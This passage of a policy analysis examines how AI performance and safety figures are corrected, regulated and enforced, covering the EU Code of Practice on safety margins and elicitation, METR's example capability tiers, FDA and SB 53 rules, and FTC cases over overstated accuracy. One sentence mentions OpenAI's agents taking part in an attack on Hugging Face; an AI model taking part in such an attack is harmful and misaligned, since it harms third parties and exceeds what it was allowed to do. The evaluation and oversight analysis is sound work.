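Many items on this list are upward corrections, so a developer could comply with the Code and have no real margin left for unknown mistakes. Measure 7.2 offers some protection. The developer must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report detailing its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. An official can then ask how much of the margin only corrects for known effects.

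Past accuracy is the most useful item on the list because a developer can measure it. OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations to predict rates of misbehaviour, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. If overestimates and underestimates were equally common, multiplying every forecast by 1.5 would still have left the forecasts too low for about a quarter of the behaviours.

### How hard the testers must try

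Appendix 3 of the Code requires testers to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. The tests must also match the model's expected use, with equivalent tools and harness. This is close to the target that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes for upward corrections, and it rules out a low token cap that real attackers wouldn't face.

The developer still has to decide who the attackers are. The Code describes one kind of attacker in detail, but for the purpose of protecting models from theft: about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. If a developer used this description for its capability tests, the full €1 million would pay for roughly 100,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each, at the average of about $10 per attempt that AISI reported. Google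 DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests.

Tests must also have external validity, meaning their results are good enough "to be used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer may show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world. As with Article 13, it can list the differences without estimating how much they change the result. The Code suggests more demanding evidence for accuracy within the test, including large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and repeated runs with different prompts and safeguards. These are examples, so a developer can choose other evidence.

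The Model Report must describe how the testers ran and scored each test, what elicitation they used and, where possible, how people did on the same tasks. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples help an official see what the tasks were like, but five samples have only a 41% chance of including misbehavior that occurs in 10% of runs.

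Most models also need testing by independent outsiders who have enough time to do it properly. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Apollo had only three days with Astra, but that doesn't prove OpenAI fell short, because the 20 days are only an example and other outsiders also tested the model. If a developer can't find a qualified outsider, it must account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

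The Code also limits the drift that can build up when developers compare each model with the one before. A developer can skip some steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. But the reference model must itself have gone through a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. This should stop developers from using one exempt model as the reference for the next. The Code doesn't settle how much weight a full assessment may put on comparisons with earlier models, which was the difficulty with Anthropic's argument for Opus 5.5.

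### An example from METR

Signatories have to write a framework that describes their tiers, tests and margins. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one could look like, although METR doesn't consider it state of the art or sufficient to make the risks acceptable.

In the example, a model reaches the first cyber tier when, after elicitation, it can solve security challenges that take a median expert eight hours, with 50% reliability. The second tier requires the same reliability on 40-hour challenges. These tiers are easy to measure, but the best current models have already passed the first. AISI estimated that they can solve such tasks with 80% reliability at a length of about 14 hours. The Code requires a tier that the model hasn't reached, so their developers would need to use the 40-hour tier or a higher one.

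The tiers also show why a margin can't replace elicitation. Suppose a developer tests a model with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and finds a 50% horizon of two hours. That is a quarter of the first tier's threshold, which looks like a generous margin. If a budget of 50 million tokens lengthened that horizon sevenfold, as it did the 80% horizon in AISI's tests, the model would reach 14 hours, well past the tier.

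The example adds little to what the Code says about the size of the margin, and repeats the Code's list almost word for word. An earlier version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on a draft of the Code, was more specific. Where the measurements allowed, the developer would express its margin as a percentage or proportion, base it on how accurate its past evaluations had been, and widen it for more severe risks. Where they didn't, it would rely on expert judgement. A developer that wants a meaningful margin would do better to copy the earlier version.

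A margin also changes if the threshold moves. In August 2025, METR's example set the tier for automated AI research at projects that take an expert 8 hours. By November, METR had raised it to 40 hours, with stricter security requirements. A real developer could make the same change under the Code, but would have to record how and why in a changelog. Anyone relying on a statement that a model is "below the tier" should check that changelog first.

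### What the Commission can enforce

The Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

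The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it has been able to request information, get access to models and recall them. These powers come from the Act, not the Code, so to act against a developer with a thin margin, the Commission would have to argue that the developer had failed to assess or reduce the risk properly.

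Outsiders will see much less than the AI Office does. The Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary. Outsiders who want to correct a published score still depend largely on what the developer puts in its system card.

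### Medical devices in the United States

The closest American counterpart to the EU's accuracy declaration concerns medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews performance data for many AI devices before they go on sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers report results for relevant patient groups, state the uncertainty in those results, describe known limitations in the labelling and plan how to monitor performance after release.

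In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how that monitoring should work, without creating any new duties. It asked which metrics to use, where the data should come from, how to detect a decline in performance when patients or clinical practice change, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' use of a device affects the results. Several of these questions also arose from the records of Epic's sepsis model.

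The FDA also addresses figures that go out of date when a manufacturer updates its device. The manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

### Frontier developers in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

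SB 53 makes the framework binding, and Kodama and Chen note that a developer can be fined for breaking its own commitments. This gives published margins some force, but it also rewards vagueness, because it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to keep an "appropriate" margin than a promise to stop five points below a threshold.

Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries can cover models the public never sees, such as those METR included in its estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

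New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California usually allows 15 days. Under the Code, developers have 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Such reports won't be enough to calculate a failure rate, because the Code requires them to describe the harm, the chain of events and the causes, but not how much people used the model.

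### Who chooses, who calculates and who checks

| | Who chooses the test conditions? | Must the correction be a number? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | No, although the accuracy must be | Often the provider before sale, an outside body for some systems, and national authorities |
| Code of Practice | The developer, but elicitation must match likely attackers and expected use | No | The AI Office and, for most models, independent evaluators |
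| FDA | The manufacturer, subject to FDA review | No general rule, although the FDA expects measured performance | The FDA, before sale for many devices |
| SB 53 | The developer | No | The state's attorney general can enforce the law, but it requires no outside audit |

The AI Act requires a performance figure but lets the provider choose the conditions under which it is measured. The Code restricts those conditions much more but allows the developer to describe its margin in words. A hospital or employer that needs a figure for its own conditions will therefore have to ask for one in its contract or run its own test.

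A good argument against writing a fixed correction into law is that the right size differs so much between tasks. A legal correction of 10% for a small token budget would have been needlessly strict for AISI's medical conversations and far too small for its cyber horizons.

A developer should still state the performance it expects. Regulators could require each developer to report the size of its correction and margin, with evidence for both, and then compare these figures with how the model performed after release. A developer whose corrections had repeatedly been too small would have to justify using the same method again.

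## Enforcement against overstated performance

A company may have to defend a performance figure it advertises, even where no law requires it to publish one. Regulators in the US and elsewhere have brought cases over AI products that allegedly worked less well in use than their sellers claimed. Most of these cases ended in settlements without an admission, so the files contain more allegations and promises than proven facts.

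### The substantiation rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasons that an objective claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. Advertising without that basis is therefore unlawful even if the claim turns out to be true. The FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, but a seller can't publish a figure first and count on testing it afterwards.

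How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider enough. A company that advertises that "tests prove" a claim needs tests that prove it. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* is stricter about health and safety claims, requiring scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively by methods their profession accepts. A company that claims its product treats a serious disease needs at least one randomised, well-controlled trial in people.

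The seller must also have evidence for anything buyers could reasonably take an advertisement to imply. This makes derating relevant to the rule. If a seller advertises "98% accurate" without naming conditions, buyers will reasonably assume that the figure applies to their own use. The seller then needs evidence about that use, and a benchmark score from a different one isn't enough.

### Workado's 98.3%

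Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that predicted whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had trained it on research abstracts for an undergraduate thesis, using half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic and non-academic text and put all the results online.

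Workado advertised the academic result, although it promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado also promised to detect text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had not trained the model on text from any of them.

Of the two non-academic figures, 74.5% is the share of all texts the model classified correctly, and 53.2% is the share of AI texts it caught. If both come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model classified 2 × 74.5 − 53.2, or 95.8%, of the human texts correctly. It would then miss almost half of the AI texts but seldom mislabel human writing. The complaint's comparison with a coin toss is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected. But the FTC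 also said in a press release that accuracy on general-purpose content was "just 53 percent", which mistakes the share of AI texts caught for overall accuracy.

A teacher needs to know how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written, and neither number measures that. If one essay in ten is AI-written and the rates above hold, then by the formula used for the sepsis alarms, about 58% of flagged essays would be AI-written and the other 42% would be honest work.

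Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order of August 2025 imposes no fine. It bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep records of the test data, any steps to prevent overlap between training and test data, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected uses. Of these records, the last would have exposed the problem, because there was no good reason to test a marketing tool on research abstracts.

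Customers may never see those records. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to publish a statement of the evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions that provision by title but doesn't contain it. The FTC also declined requests from two advocacy groups to require independent testing, saying the ban on unsupported claims was enough protection.

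### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

IntelliVision made facial recognition software that, among other uses, let people unlock a home security system. The company advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces and "cannot be fooled" by photos or videos. It also told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

IntelliVision submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* alleges that error rates in those tests differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 none of the company's algorithms was among NIST's 100 best at avoiding a common error, failing to recognise the right person. The millions of faces came from images of about 100,000 people, which IntelliVision altered to create more versions. Like paraphrases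 in a safety test, altered pictures of one face add less variety than pictures of different people.

Even much better tests could not have supported two of the claims. No finite test can show that a difference in error rates is exactly zero, or that a system can never be fooled. If the software had rejected 300 different photos and videos in IntelliVision's tests, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still have been 1%, and an attacker would have looked for something outside those 300.

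"Bias" also has several meanings. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, voted for the complaint but denied that it defined the word. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he argues that equal error rates are one possible definition and not necessarily the best, but that a seller that leaves the word undefined must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. By the same argument, a developer that advertises "graduate-level reasoning" would need evidence for much more than its score on GPQA. This is one commissioner's reasoning, though it follows the 1984 statement closely.

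IntelliVision also settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's proposed order, which it later made final, required the company to base any claim about accuracy, bias or spoofing on competent testing. The company also had to record how many images each test used and how many different people they showed, because a reader needs both numbers to correct for clustering.

### Evolv's scanners

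Evolv Technologies makes AI-based walk-through weapons scanners, and more than 800 US schools had them. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a school's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

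Evolv's promises conflict because they depend on the same sensitivity setting. A setting that detects more knives will also flag more laptops and water bottles. If the 50% means that half of the people without weapons set off an alarm, staff at a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 bags or pockets every morning, and the labour savings would disappear. A useful claim would have included, for a single setting, the share of weapons found and the share of harmless visitors stopped.

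The FTC alleged that Evolv had also advertised a sports security centre's test report as the work of a "fully independent third party" (Ferguson, 2024). It also alleged that Evolv had helped to design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that the public version gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3 and left out its failure to detect non-ferrous metals. An outside test is much weaker evidence when the vendor influences what it covers and what the report omits.

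A federal court approved the settlement in December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bans unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs and test results. It also let certain schools cancel their contracts, but not schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying or had bought more after at least 45 days of use. The order probably excluded these schools because they had already seen how the scanners performed in their own buildings. A buyer's own trial is the best form of derating, but it may weaken a later complaint of misleading advertising.

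Evolv paid nothing and admitted nothing. In a statement reproduced in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company says it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is hard to reconcile with the allegation, in Ferguson's summary, that the scanners didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. No court has decided which account is right. There was no refund because, as Ferguson explains, the section of law that the FTC used has permitted only orders against present or future conduct since a Supreme Court decision in 2021.

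### Hospitals, drive-throughs and cars

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' records for at least four large hospitals in the state. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must either explain how it defines and calculates any such figure or hire an independent auditor to confirm the figure.

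Supporting a rate that low takes a very large sample. Even if a reviewer found no severe errors, the rule of three would require about 300,000 summaries for an upper bound of 1 in 100,000. A hospital with 500 patients and one summary per patient per day would need about 600 days to produce them, and the reviewer would have to catch every severe error. Definitions matter just as much. If the rate were per sentence and each summary had 20 sentences, up to one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error. The settlement therefore calls for the right information, but a hospital can compare two vendors' rates only if both use the same definition.

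Presto Automation sold an AI system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that it removed the need for human order-taking. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors, found that the version Presto had deployed needed human help with the vast majority of orders. Workers at a remote site provided much of that help, so a restaurant might have seen no employee step in. An automation rate that ignores the remote workers could be accurate for a manager deciding how many staff to schedule, but it is badly misleading for an investor, because Presto had to pay those workers. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no penalty.

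The California Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because a driver has to supervise both systems at all times. Unlike the cases above, this one went to a hearing. An administrative judge found the marketing deceptive and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department accepted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing first. Tesla did so, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences. A product name can imply a level of performance without giving a number or conditions, and a note elsewhere that the driver must stay alert may not correct that impression.

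Regulators outside the US have also acted over conditions missing from companies' claims. Italy's competition authority investigated whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. It closed the case around the start of 2026, without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, after the company promised clearer warnings. Users who read such a warning learn to expect less, but not how much less. In 2023 South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined Tesla 2.85 billion won, about $2.2 million, partly because its cars' range in cold weather was up to 50.5% shorter than advertised. At that shortfall, a car with an advertised range of 400 km would go only 198 km in the cold. Although this case concerned batteries rather than AI, it is the closest parallel to derating a transistor.

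### How far the cases generalise

The sellers failed to state or respect the conditions of their tests. Workado applied a test result to a kind of text on which the same model had done much worse. Evolv influenced a test that it cited as independent, and it didn't name a sensitivity setting in its claims about weapons and false alarms. Presto left part of the human work out of its account of automation. A buyer could have discovered several of these failures by asking what the seller had tested, at which setting, and who had paid for the test.

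These files can't show how common such claims are or how large a typical correction should be, because regulators choose cases they expect to win, and those are much easier to win when contrary evidence already exists. The students in Norway had published figures that contradicted Workado's claims, and NIST had published figures that contradicted IntelliVision's. A company that makes such claims about a product nobody has tested under realistic conditions violates the same rule but is harder to catch.

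The cases also involve bigger exaggerations than most benchmark disputes. The 99.9% that OpenAI cites for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 is a real score, and ARC Prize has published the harness and settings behind it. An advertiser that used the score to sell office software without stating those conditions would be in a weaker position, because buyers might take it as a promise about their own work.

### The FTC's policy in 2025 and 2026

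The IntelliVision and Evolv complaints both date from the last months of the Biden administration. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its earlier orders and, where appropriate, change or withdraw any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC first acted on this in December 2025, when it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*).

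The FTC's original order banned Rytr, whose tool could write product reviews, from offering any service that did so. The FTC later voted 2 to 0 to vacate the order, concluding that the alleged facts didn't amount to a violation and that the order burdened innovation. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), the FTC now considers it wrong to condemn a technology merely because someone could misuse it.

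That reversal doesn't weaken the substantiation rule much, because the Rytr order concerned what customers might do with the tool, not a false claim about how well it worked. In the same announcement, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do, and its record so far supports this. It made the Workado order final in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan came out, and that order restricts only claims the company can't support. The FTC's Evolv case page shows no sign that the agency has reopened the Evolv order, although a web page is weak evidence.

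On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. By early October the FTC had not announced a complaint against any of the companies, and an inquiry can end without one.

In its 1984 policy statement, the FTC wrote that industry-wide demands for advertising evidence had been costly and had done little or nothing for enforcement compared with individual cases. It also expected to keep most such investigations private until they were complete. This gives some reason for caution about what the inquiry into AI developers will produce, although that inquiry may not be about advertising. If it does cover safety claims, the FTC could ask for the sample sizes and test conditions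 that system cards leave out, but the public might see the answers only if a case follows.

### Claims that understate danger

Consumer law works best when a buyer pays for performance, including protection, and doesn't get it. A company that buys an agent because it "resists 99.79% of attacks" relies on that figure, and a regulator could treat the figure as a claim about a safety feature that needs scientific evidence. The FTC challenged Evolv's claims, which were also about protection.

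Consumer law is harder to apply to a developer's false statement that its model can't help anyone build a weapon. The law generally requires that a misleading statement matter to consumers' decisions, but a customer who wants help with spreadsheets may still get what they paid for, and the people at risk may never have bought or used the product. If the statement appears in a system card, the developer can also argue that it isn't advertising. Investors might have a better case, since a hidden danger could lead to lawsuits or a ban that lowers the value of their shares, but securities law protects investors, not the public.

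California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban covers system cards as well as advertisements, and enforcing it does not require proof that a customer relied on the statement.

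But SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. In this respect it is weaker than the substantiation rule, which requires evidence even when the developer honestly believes its claim. Suppose a developer announces that its model poses no serious cyber risk, based on a test whose weak elicitation greatly understated what the model can do. The substantiation rule would require evidence that the test matched what attackers can do, whereas under SB 53 the developer could answer that it believed the result and that other developers test the same way.

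The outcome would depend on what a court considers reasonable, and better testing standards could gradually make it harder for a developer to defend a statement as reasonable. A developer that complies with the EU's Code of Practice by matching the elicitation likely attackers would use would struggle to explain why a much weaker test was a reasonable basis for a statement in California.

The miscounted staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would be hard to prosecute. A prosecutor would have to show that the miscount was material to the risk and that Anthropic had acted unreasonably or in bad faith. Materiality would be difficult to show, because METR agreed with the report's conclusion despite the miscount.

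SB 53 also covers only the largest harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapons attack. The ban would usually not cover a developer that understated how much its model helps with ordinary fraud. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold, so a developer may care more about bad publicity than the fine.

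Violations are also hard to detect. Outsiders could check Workado's claim against test results that anyone could download, but when a claim concerns dangerous capability, the developer often holds the most important evidence. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations, which gives the attorney general one way to learn of a misleading statement. Regular access for independent testers would provide another way, without requiring an employee to risk a career.
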